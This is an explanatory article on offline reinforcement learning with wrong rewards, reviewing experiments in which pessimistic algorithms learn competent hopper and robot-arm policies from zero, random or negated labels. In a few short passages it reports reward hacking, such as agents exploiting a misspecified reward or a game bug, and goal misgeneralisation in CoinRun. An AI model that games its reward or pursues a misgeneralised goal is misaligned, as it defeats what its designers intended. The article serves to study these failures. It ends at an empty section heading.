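# Unreliable Rewards in Offline Reinforcement Learning: Why a Policy Can Look Competent When Its Reward Is Wrong

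## Learning from recorded data with a reward that cannot be tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The agent usually gathers its own experience by trial and error, which is called online RL. In offline RL, it learns from a fixed set of recordings of what someone or something else did, and it does not act in the world until training is over.

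Learning from recorded data is useful where trial and error would be unsafe or hard to simulate. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment, where a half-trained program cannot be allowed to choose therapies for patients, but hospitals already hold years of treatment histories. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add recommendation systems and online education, where people are part of the environment and accurate simulators are hard to build. The drawback is that nobody sees during training what pursuing the reward leads to.

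### The formal setting

The running example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling over. It is a standard test problem in the field.

Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the hopper, the state lists the positions and velocities of the body and joints, the action sets the torque at each joint, and the physics simulator supplies the transitions. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

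$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when starting from state $s$ and following $\pi$; the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Most algorithms estimate $Q$ through a recursion, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

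$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

Offline RL learns from a dataset of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each recording the state, the action taken, the reward label and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced these records, perhaps a human operator, an older program or a mixture of several. The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that occur in them. Coverage is the degree to which the data include what a particular policy would do. Jiang and Xie measure it by dividing how often the policy would visit each pair by how often the pair occurs in the data, and taking the largest ratio. The ratio is infinite if the policy would visit a pair that never occurs in the data.

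The intended reward expresses what the designers want (papers usually call it the true reward). The training reward is the set of labels the algorithm actually receives. Regret is how much less intended return a policy gets than the best possible policy.

Suppose that someone has made a sign error, so that the hopper's training reward favours moving backwards. Neither an online nor an offline agent can detect the error, because both take the reward as given. But the online agent will at some point happen to move backwards, collect more reward for it and do it more often, and engineers will soon see the robot hopping the wrong way. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately trained online agents on nine flawed rewards. Five of these led to policies with low intended reward, including a traffic controller that kept a car from ever joining the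 motorway because merging would have lowered the average speed. In an offline run, the agent never hops, and the engineers see only estimates of return, which the algorithm computes from the same faulty labels.

Better statistics do not help with this. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from data recorded under another policy, by reweighting or modeling the recorded rewards. Given enough data, the engineers can use it to predict very accurately how much backward movement the policy will produce.

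### Where the labels come from

Often an engineer writes the reward as a formula. For the hopper, it might add forward speed and a bonus for staying upright, then subtract a penalty for effort. Pan and colleagues sort the errors in such formulas into three kinds. Misweighting includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for effort. Ontological errors substitute a different quantity for the intended one, such as the speed of the foot for the speed of the body. Errors of scope measure only part of the relevant time or space. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes some errors to the designer's beliefs about the agent. An engineer who assumes that the robot can only advance by hopping will not think to penalise a forward dive.

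Other labels are outcomes that a system happened to log. A recommender logs clicks and viewing time because they are easy to count, while user satisfaction is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction. Medical records are similarly biased towards what the hospital measured before the patient went home.

People can also score behaviour directly. A rater who marks video clips of the hopper out of ten can judge only what the camera shows, and different raters may use the scale differently. Asking people which of two clips they prefer avoids the problem of scale. Engineers then fit a model that predicts a reward consistent with the choices. This learned reward can depend on the wrong feature. If people tended to prefer clips in which the hopper held its body high, for example, the model may reward height. *Optimal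 Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as a weighted sum, $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is what people actually find acceptable and $s$ is something that happened to accompany it in the preference data.

Finally, some transitions have no reward label, and an engineer fills in a default value, usually zero. An unlabelled success then receives the same reward as an unlabelled failure.

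Few of these errors leave a visible mark in the dataset. A label of 0.8 for the wrong thing looks like any other 0.8.

### Guessed values and pessimism

Offline RL has another difficulty that would exist even with a perfect reward. The standard remedy strongly influences the effect of a wrong reward.

The simplest use of recorded data is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions and involves no reward. Even this is fragile, because small errors lead the policy into states that the data do not contain, where it makes more errors. Levine and colleagues give bounds for a policy that learns from optimal actions and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow like $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can collect new states by running its own policy, and get correct actions for them, the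 growth is only $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first bound allows mistakes throughout the episode, while the second allows about one.

To do better than the recorded behaviour, an agent must choose different actions, so it has to estimate the value of actions that nobody took. The recursive update for $Q$ uses the value of the policy's own next action in state $s'$, and if the data contain nothing like that action, the neural network's estimate of its value is a guess. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Maximisation makes the error worse because the policy selects actions whose estimates happen to be too high, and the recursion then passes the inflated values back to earlier states.

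Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the hopper with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One agent learned from a large and varied dataset of a million time steps, one from the data that another DDPG agent was collecting at the time, and one from a million transitions by an expert. Each did much worse than the agent that produced its data. The second comparison is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data and differed only in which one was acting. With the expert data, the learner soon began to favour actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. An online agent that overrates an action will try it, get less reward than it predicted, and revise the estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so, as they point out, its estimate is never corrected.

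Pessimism is the general name for the remedy: assign low value to whatever the data barely cover. Jiang and Xie explain it with a choice among single actions. Suppose that the records contain 1,000 trials of a gentle push with an average reward of 0.70, plausibly between 0.67 and 0.73, and two trials of a violent push with an average of 0.90, plausibly anywhere from 0.20 to 1. An algorithm that trusts averages picks the violent push. A pessimistic one ranks actions by the lower end of the range, $R^-(a)$, and picks the gentle one. Call its choice $\hat a$ and the truly best action $a^*$. If the ranges are valid, the true reward of $\hat a$ is at least $R^-(\hat a)$, which is at least $R^-(a^*)$ because $\hat a$ has the highest lower end. Therefore

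$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(a^*)$$

The loss depends only on how uncertain the best action is, even if the data cover the other actions badly. The same idea applies to long sequences of decisions. If the data cover one good policy, a pessimistic algorithm will do about as well as that policy, whereas the guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every candidate policy.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list the forms that pessimism takes in practice. Some algorithms hold the learned policy near the behaviour policy. Others subtract a penalty from state-action pairs that are rare in the data, or exclude rare actions altogether. A further group lowers the value estimates themselves, either through a penalty during training or by evaluating the policy against the least favourable value function that still fits the data.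 Six algorithms will come up repeatedly:

- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down its value estimates during training, with a counterweight that raises them for recorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the policy's expected value then lies below its true value, though this need not hold for each single action.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) fits values using only actions that occur in the data, then imitates the better ones.
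- ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) trains the policy against a critic that rates it as poorly, relative to the behaviour policy, as the data allow.
- PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration) repeatedly computes the lowest value function compatible with the data for its current policy, then shifts probability towards the actions that this function still rates highly.
- AWR (advantage-weighted regression) is behaviour cloning with weights: recorded actions that turned out better than expected count for more.
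- Decision Transformer treats the problem as sequence prediction, and predicts which action would follow in a recording that went on to achieve a given return.

The last two have no explicit penalty for unfamiliar actions. They stay close to the data because imitation is how they learn.

This pessimism addresses missing data but not false reward labels, unless the designers extend it to the reward, as some methods do. A thousand recordings of an action with the wrong reward label produce a narrow range of estimates around the wrong value, and a pessimistic algorithm will rely on them.

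### Misspecification, hacking and misgeneralisation

When a trained agent does the wrong thing, it matters whether the fault lies in the reward or in what the agent learned from it.

A reward is misspecified when the training reward differs from the intended one in a way that changes which policies count as good. Doubling every reward is harmless because the ranking of policies stays the same. Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a misspecified reward by finding behaviour that earns a high training return and a low intended one. Misspecification does not always lead to reward hacking. In one of their tasks, an Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the intended reward was the score. The larger models generally scored well anyway because a plane that survives keeps passing checkpoints and collecting points, though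 some agents found a bug that let them halt the plane at the start.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards agents only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term only when the agent remains competent in the new situation. An agent that merely gets stuck has failed to generalise its abilities, which is a different and usually less harmful failure.

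The two faults also have different remedies. Correcting the reward would not have helped the CoinRun agents, which needed more varied experience. In offline RL, that means recording more data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can also have both faults, with an imperfect goal that then generalises badly.

All of these terms describe ways in which behaviour goes wrong, but offline RL can also produce good behaviour from a wrong reward. Li and colleagues trained capable hoppers with rewards that contained no information about the task. This would be very surprising in online training from scratch, where the reward is nearly the only thing that separates good behaviour from bad. An offline agent can also learn from the recorded actions, which often come from people or programs already skilled at the task, and pessimism keeps the agent close to those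 actions. So when an offline policy performs well, the reward may not be the cause, and a different reward might have produced much the same policy.

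## Experiments in which wrong rewards produced good policies

Shin, Brown and Dragan found some of the evidence while working on *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), which aimed to learn rewards from people's choices between recorded clips and then train policies offline on those rewards. To judge a learned reward by the policy it produces, they needed datasets on which a bad reward leads to a bad policy. They therefore took D4RL, a widely used collection of offline RL datasets, and replaced every reward in a dataset with zero in one version and with the dataset's average reward in another. Because every transition in a version has the same reward, neither version separates good actions from bad ones.

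Most D4RL dataset names combine the task and the source of the recordings. For simulated robots such as the hopper, "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained agent and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" data mix medium and expert recordings, and "medium-replay" data contain all recordings from an agent's training up to the medium level. The table shows the AWR policies' intended return on some of the datasets, averaged over three training runs.

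| Dataset | Intended reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| hopper-expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On hopper-medium, the constant reward did as well as the intended one. It scored slightly higher, but the difference means little with three runs and no error bars. The zero reward lowered the return by about a sixth. In maze2d-medium, however, where a ball has to reach a fixed target, a policy trained without an informative reward did worse than random movement. In the recordings, the ball travels between randomly chosen points, so the actions alone don't indicate which destination matters.

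The last column of the original tables, labeled only "RANDOM", almost certainly gives the return of a policy that acts at random, though a reader could mistake it for a third kind of wrong reward. Its values are the same for all five halfcheetah datasets and do not change between the tables for different algorithms. Li and colleagues, who learned of this work after submitting their own, describe its wrong rewards as "random or zero", which appears to be a misreading.

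The journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), keeps the AWR returns and adds results for CQL, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) and BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ to remedy extrapolation error, and both BCQ and BEAR confine the policy to actions that the data support. On maze2d-medium, BCQ fell from 106.6 with the intended reward to 28.5 when all rewards were set to zero, and CQL fell from 107.9 to 19.6. BEAR scored 18.6 with the intended reward and 22.5 with zeros, both below the random policy's score.

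BEAR's result shows that an unchanged score can mean that an algorithm learned little from any reward. The same problem affects some of the AWR results. Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance on expert data, but AWR earned only 468 on halfcheetah-expert with the intended reward, and it earned less from expert hopper data than from medium data. BEAR supports the conclusion better. On halfcheetah-expert, it earned 11,329 with the intended reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

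### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues went further and tested three kinds of misleading reward: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the negative of the intended reward. The hopper's intended reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step it stays upright, so the negated reward penalizes staying upright as well as moving forward.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer on 15 D4RL datasets, five each for hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. Walker2d is a two-legged robot that, like the hopper, can fall. Halfcheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. Including tuning runs and further benchmarks, the study trained about 16,000 agents. Each reported score averages ten training runs with 50 test episodes per run.

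D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and a policy can exceed 100. For the hopper, those endpoints correspond to returns of about −20 and 3,234. These are the scores of ATAC, next to those of the recorded behaviour and of a behaviour-cloning policy:

| Dataset | Recorded | Clone | Intended | Zero | Random | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
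| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

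On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with each of the three wrong rewards than with the intended one, by several times the standard errors, which were at most 1.5 points. PSPI also did well there, scoring 94.5 with the intended reward and 88.4 to 92.7 with the wrong ones. On walker2d-medium, the wrong rewards lowered ATAC's scores by 10 to 14 points, but the resulting policies were still better than the recorded behaviour or the clone.

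Wrong rewards did more harm on the medium-replay datasets. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC lost about a quarter of its score with random rewards and more than half with negated ones. It still scored much higher than the data, which include an agent's clumsy early attempts. PSPI's score fell from 101.4 to 31.0 with the negated reward, although its hopper stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every run. The bonus for staying upright is worth about 31 by itself, so the robot was probably standing almost still. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the variety of the recordings, which contain many ways of staying upright, so an algorithm needs an informative reward to pick out the fast ones.

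On halfcheetah, wrong rewards rarely produced anything better than imitation. ATAC's advantage over the clone almost disappeared on halfcheetah-medium, and on halfcheetah-medium-expert the policies it trained on wrong rewards scored below both the clone and the average recording. With negated rewards on the medium-expert data, four of the five algorithms scored close to the medium data's average of 40.7: ATAC 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4. The reward here determined which of the two recorded behaviours a policy adopted, and these four had apparently adopted the worse one.

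Halfcheetah-random also contains a false positive for robustness. ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, so it performed poorly even with the intended one. CQL scored 30.7 with the intended reward, which shows that an algorithm could use the reward on these data, and it lost all of that performance without it.

### Which algorithms depended on the reward

The five algorithms differed widely in how well they performed with wrong rewards. ATAC and PSPI usually kept much of their performance on hopper and walker2d. Changing the reward had little effect on Decision Transformer on most datasets. IQL was less consistent. CQL almost completely failed with wrong rewards on four of the five walker2d datasets; on the fifth, the expert data, it scored about 108 whatever the reward. Giving CQL the same network architecture as ATAC did not prevent the failures.

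But the failures of CQL and IQL are hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues changed more than the reward in the wrong-reward runs on hopper and walker2d. They also deleted the terminal transitions, the steps at which the robot falls and the episode ends. If they had kept these transitions, the algorithm would in effect have treated the fallen state as lasting forever, and an agent could have remained within the data by falling over and staying down. They deleted the whole transitions instead of just the end-of-episode flags because D4RL stores a placeholder in those transitions where the next state should be.

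To separate the two changes, Li and colleagues trained four of the algorithms again with the intended reward but without the terminal transitions. They left out Decision Transformer, which does not use terminal signals. On walker2d-medium, the scores were as follows:

| Algorithm | Intended | Intended, falls removed | Zero, falls removed | Random, falls removed | Negated, falls removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
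| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.6 | – | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC and PSPI, so the effect of the wrong rewards is easy to see. But CQL collapsed even with the correct reward, so we cannot attribute its failure on walker2d to the wrong labels, and that failure does not show that CQL is especially sensitive to them. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's value estimates become unstable when no transition marks the end of an episode.

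With the falls removed, IQL did better on walker2d-medium with any of the wrong rewards than with the intended one. On walker2d-medium-expert, it scored 28.0 with the intended reward and 106.2 with zero rewards. This may be because a zero reward makes every value easy to estimate, so IQL could still imitate the data, whereas its value estimates under the intended reward were inaccurate.

The ablation covers only one direction, since Li and colleagues did not report wrong-reward runs with the terminal transitions left in. Their hopper and walker2d results therefore come from data with the moments of failure removed. Mislabeling the rewards in an ordinary dataset, without removing those transitions, may produce a different outcome. This does not affect halfcheetah, because its episodes never end early.

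### How tuning helped

Li and colleagues also used the intended reward to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, although the agents never received that reward. For every dataset and kind of reward, they tried up to four pessimism settings per algorithm, except for Decision Transformer, which has no such setting. They kept the setting that scored best by the intended reward in two trial runs, then trained ten new agents with it.

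Tuning probably mattered a good deal. In ATAC and PSPI, the main setting is a coefficient that controls how closely the value estimates must agree with the recorded rewards. Lower values make the algorithm more pessimistic and give the reward less influence. With the negated reward, one of the two lowest values performed best on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets for each algorithm. With the intended reward, the low values performed best on only eight datasets for ATAC and seven for PSPI. Tuning therefore tended to reduce the reward's influence when the reward was harmful. An engineer who has only the wrong reward could not make that choice from training returns.

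CQL on halfcheetah-medium-replay offers a rough comparison between tuned and untuned runs. The best weight on its pessimism penalty was 0.1 with the intended reward and 100 with each of the wrong rewards. With these weights, CQL scored 48.2 on the intended reward and 34.2 on zero rewards. Shin and colleagues used fixed settings recommended by a CQL author, and on the dataset of the same name their agent's return dropped from 5,603 to −512, worse than a random policy. The implementations may also differ in other ways, so tuning may not fully explain the difference.

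Two trial runs were sometimes too few to give a reliable average. PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 on hopper-medium-expert during tuning but 58.8 in the ten new runs. The tuned results are best read as showing how well these algorithms can do with a wrong reward when someone knows how cautious to make them.

### Robot-arm tasks and a strong clone

The result might depend on falling, which is a conspicuous kind of failure, so Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm has to complete tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. For each of 15 tasks, they recorded ten attempts by a hand-written program that can do the task and 100 by the same program with random noise added to its movements. They then tested each policy on 50 goals that were not in the data.

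The intended reward was shifted to lie between −1 and 0, so that every step before completion is penalised and finishing quickly is best. Negated rewards and random labels are instead positive or zero at every step. Failed attempts ran for 500 steps, so they generally collected the most training reward under these labels. An agent that simply maximised either kind of label would have reason to avoid finishing.

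ATAC often completed the task even when trained with the wrong reward. On peg insertion, it succeeded in 82% of tests with the intended reward, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated rewards. On a reaching task, the corresponding figures were 86%, 81%, 83% and 81%. Behavioral cloning succeeded in 58% of peg insertion tests and 59% of reaching tests. On an object-pushing task, ATAC's success rate fell from 48% with the intended reward to 27% with the negated one, still above behavioral cloning's 19%.

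The clone, however, had a higher success rate than ATAC with the intended reward on six of the 15 tasks. It succeeded in 72% of bin-picking tests, compared with 41% for ATAC, and in 57% of box-closing tests, compared with 20%. Li and colleagues think that overfitting or the difficulty of estimating values over long episodes may have limited the offline RL algorithms' performance. ATAC with negated rewards beat the clone on nine tasks, but by only one or two percentage points on two of them.

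Success with a wrong reward is weak evidence of robustness when the clone, which uses no reward, also succeeds. In the button-pressing task, CQL succeeded in 88% of tests with the intended reward and 83% to 94% with the wrong ones, but the clone succeeded in 98%, so the task did not require the algorithm to learn anything from the reward. The reward made more difference to CQL's performance in the door-opening task, where its success rate fell from 82% with the intended reward to 7% with zero rewards and 0% with negated rewards. Decision Transformer opened the door in every test with all four kinds of label, but it almost never inserted the peg with any of them.

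As with the missing falls, how the recordings ended mattered. Li and colleagues changed Meta-World so that an episode stopped on success, and they marked the successful state as final. In the unmodified benchmark, every attempt lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and Li and colleagues do not expect such data to make up for a wrong reward in general. Their evidence comes from model-free algorithms and from tasks in which the agent receives numerical measurements. They list model-based algorithms and image datasets as open cases.

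### How much imitation explains

Some of these results require nothing beyond imitation. Shin and colleagues prove this for AWR with zero rewards. AWR adjusts its policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\log \pi(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(R_{s,a}-V(s)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $R_{s,a}$ is the recorded return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly AWR favours the better actions. If every reward is zero, $R_{s,a}$ and $V(s)$ are both zero, so the exponential equals 1 for every action. That leaves only $\log\pi(a|s)$, which is the objective of behaviour cloning. The score of 964 on hopper-medium therefore came from behaviour cloning.

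A positive constant reward gives longer recordings a higher return, so AWR gives their actions more weight. Episode length is therefore informative even though the reward labels are not. Consistent with this, the average reward beat the zero reward on all five hopper datasets, where episodes vary in length, but on only three of the five halfcheetah datasets, where they don't.

Imitation also explains the results on the expert datasets, since a policy that copies an expert can perform like one without any reward. On halfcheetah-medium, it explains why policies trained on wrong rewards mostly scored close to the clone. It less easily explains policies that far outperform both the clone and the data. For example, ATAC scored 65.7 on hopper-medium-replay with zero rewards, while the clone scored 26.7 and the recorded behaviour averaged 15.0.

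Part of that gap may reflect a weakness in the clone used for comparison. The clone chooses each action from the current state alone, while Decision Transformer sees the last 20 steps. When all rewards are zero, the returns Decision Transformer receives as input are also zero, so it becomes an imitator with a longer memory. In that setting it scored 60.7 on hopper-medium-replay, nearly as much as ATAC, and came within a point of ATAC on walker2d-medium. A longer memory is therefore enough to beat the simple clone on some datasets, even without pessimism about unfamiliar actions.

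Hopper-medium is harder to explain this way. With zero rewards, ATAC scored 94.0 there, Decision Transformer 63.5 and the clone 53.3. ATAC's zero-reward hopper did well because it hardly ever fell, though it was no faster than the recorded one. The recorded hopper stayed upright for an average of 457 steps, the clone for 541 and the ATAC agent with the intended reward for 808. With each of the wrong rewards, ATAC kept it upright for more than 997 of the 1,000 steps. Converting the scores back into returns gives about 3.1 points of intended reward per step for the recorded behaviour, 3.4 for ATAC with the intended reward and 3.0 for ATAC with zeros.

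On hopper-random, the same calculation makes the best result look less impressive. ATAC with the negated reward lasted 959 steps on average, more than ten times as long as with the intended reward. But it earned only about one point per step, which is the bonus for being upright with almost nothing added for speed. The agent had learned to stand, even though its data came from a robot moving at random and its reward penalized staying upright.

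## How caution and biased data can stand in for the reward

Li and colleagues attribute that hopper's ability to stay upright to the algorithm's pessimism and the way the recordings end, rather than to the reward. Pessimism lowers the value the algorithm assigns to any course of action that eventually leads outside the data. In many datasets, the policies that can stay inside the data indefinitely also score well on the intended reward. Because the falls were deleted, the data don't show what happens after a hopper starts to fall, so a policy has to keep the hopper upright to stay within the data.

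The explanation could apply widely, since *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism towards unfamiliar actions as the field's dominant design principle.

### A choice between lava and a key

A small example shows how strong the pessimism has to be. An agent makes a single choice at the start. Action L takes it into lava, where the recording stops. Action R takes it to a key, where it can stay forever. The intended reward is −1 for touching the lava and +1 for each step at the key. Suppose someone reverses the labels, so that L gives a reward of +1 and each step at the key gives −1. The discount factor is 0.9.

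The data contain nothing after the lava, so the algorithm has to assign some value to whatever comes next. Call this value $-\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger pessimism. Then

$$Q(L)=1-0.9\lambda,\qquad Q(R)=0-0.9-0.9^2-0.9^3-\dots=-9$$

R has the higher value only if $1-0.9\lambda<-9$, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 11.1. With less pessimism, the agent walks into the lava, which is the better choice under the reversed labels. With more, it goes to the key and receives a penalty at every step, because an endless series of known penalties has a higher value than taking actions outside the data.

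Other labels require less pessimism:

| Training reward | Q(L) | Q(R) | λ needed to choose the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | −1 − 0.9λ | 9 | 0 is enough |
| Zero | −0.9λ | 0 | anything above 0 |
| Random between 0 and 1, worst case | 1 − 0.9λ | 0 | above 1.1 |
| Reversed | 1 − 0.9λ | −9 | above 11.1 |

The amount of reward error an agent can tolerate therefore depends on how pessimistic it is. An agent with $\lambda=5$ would find the key with zero or random labels but not with reversed ones. This fits the tuning results for ATAC and PSPI, which usually needed one of their most pessimistic settings when the reward was negated.

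The threshold also rises when the agent gives more weight to the distant future. For a discount factor $\gamma$, it is $1/\gamma+1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 101 at $\gamma=0.99$, the discount factor used in the hopper experiments. Li and colleagues state a similar requirement for goal-reaching tasks. If labels lie between −1 and 1, the return from staying at the goal forever can be as low as $-1/(1-\gamma)$, so the algorithm has to value every interrupted path below that.

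A dataset that marks the lava as a final state effectively sets $\lambda=0$, because algorithms normally assign zero value to everything after a final state. Deleting the falls from the hopper and walker2d data avoided this problem.

### The constraint implied by pessimism

The same reasoning extends to long sequences of decisions. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, $r$ the intended reward and $\tilde r$ the training reward, and write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Define a cost that is zero on the data and one everywhere else:

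$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu(s,a)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves approximately as if it were solving the problem

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected number of steps the policy spends outside the support, with later steps discounted. It cannot be negative, so the constraint admits only policies that never leave the support. The algorithm maximises the training reward among those policies, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. None of the algorithms in the study includes the constraint explicitly. It arises only from the low value they assign to missing data. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the support the "survival instinct".

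The proof replaces the constraint with a penalty. It uses the reward $\tilde r-kc$, where $\tilde r$ is the training reward and $c$ is 0 on the data and 1 everywhere else. If $k$ is large, a policy that does well under this reward will rarely leave the data. The algorithm never receives this reward, but labelling the data with it would produce the same dataset as labelling with $\tilde r$, because the penalty is zero on every recorded transition.

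An algorithm is admissible, in the terminology of the proof, if it has low regret under every reward that matches the labels on the data and lies between some $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. Pessimism provides this property. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, $\pi^\dagger$ the best policy for the training reward that stays within the support, and $L(\pi)$ the algorithm's pessimistic estimate of a policy's return. For any reward $\bar r$ of this kind,

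$$J_{\bar r}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi^\dagger)\;\approx\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger)$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ is a lower bound on the return, whatever the reward is outside the data. The second holds because the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest $L$. The final approximation improves as the dataset grows, because $\pi^\dagger$ visits only recorded state-action pairs and more data reduces the uncertainty about them.

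Now take $\bar r$ to be the penalised reward $\tilde r-kc$. Apart from a small statistical error, this gives

$$J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)-k\,J_c(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger)$$

The penalty can only lower the left-hand side, so the learned policy must earn about as much training return as $\pi^\dagger$. It must also spend little time outside the data. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, two policies' training returns cannot differ by more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, and rearranging the inequality gives

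$$J_c(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2}{k(1-\gamma)}$$

Doubling the penalty halves this limit. The full proof uses Lagrange multipliers and its constants depend on the problem, but it relies on the same penalised reward.

The argument works because uncertainty about unfamiliar actions depends mainly on the number of recordings, whatever their labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes this explicit for sequences of decisions in a class of MDPs with linear structure. Its uncertainty term for each state-action pair depends on which pairs occur in the data, whatever their rewards and whether or not they are labeled. The reward still affects uncertainty indirectly, because it influences which pairs the policy visits.

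Li and colleagues show that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are admissible, including some that learn a model of the environment. They do not show this for CQL, IQL or Decision Transformer. Their theory therefore does not directly explain why Decision Transformer is insensitive to the reward, which may be due to imitation alone.

The worst-case guarantee requires far more pessimism than the experiments used. With $\gamma=0.99$, limiting the learned policy to one discounted step outside the data requires a penalty $k$ of about 200. A policy that permanently left the data would then have a value of about −20,000. Li and colleagues' implementation of ATAC and PSPI kept value targets at or above −200 when no label was below −1, and lowered this limit in proportion for more negative labels. This allows the 101 that the lava example needs at this discount factor, but not the pessimism that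 the general bound requires. The theory describes a mechanism that fits the benchmark results but does not guarantee them.

### Why cloning can leave the data

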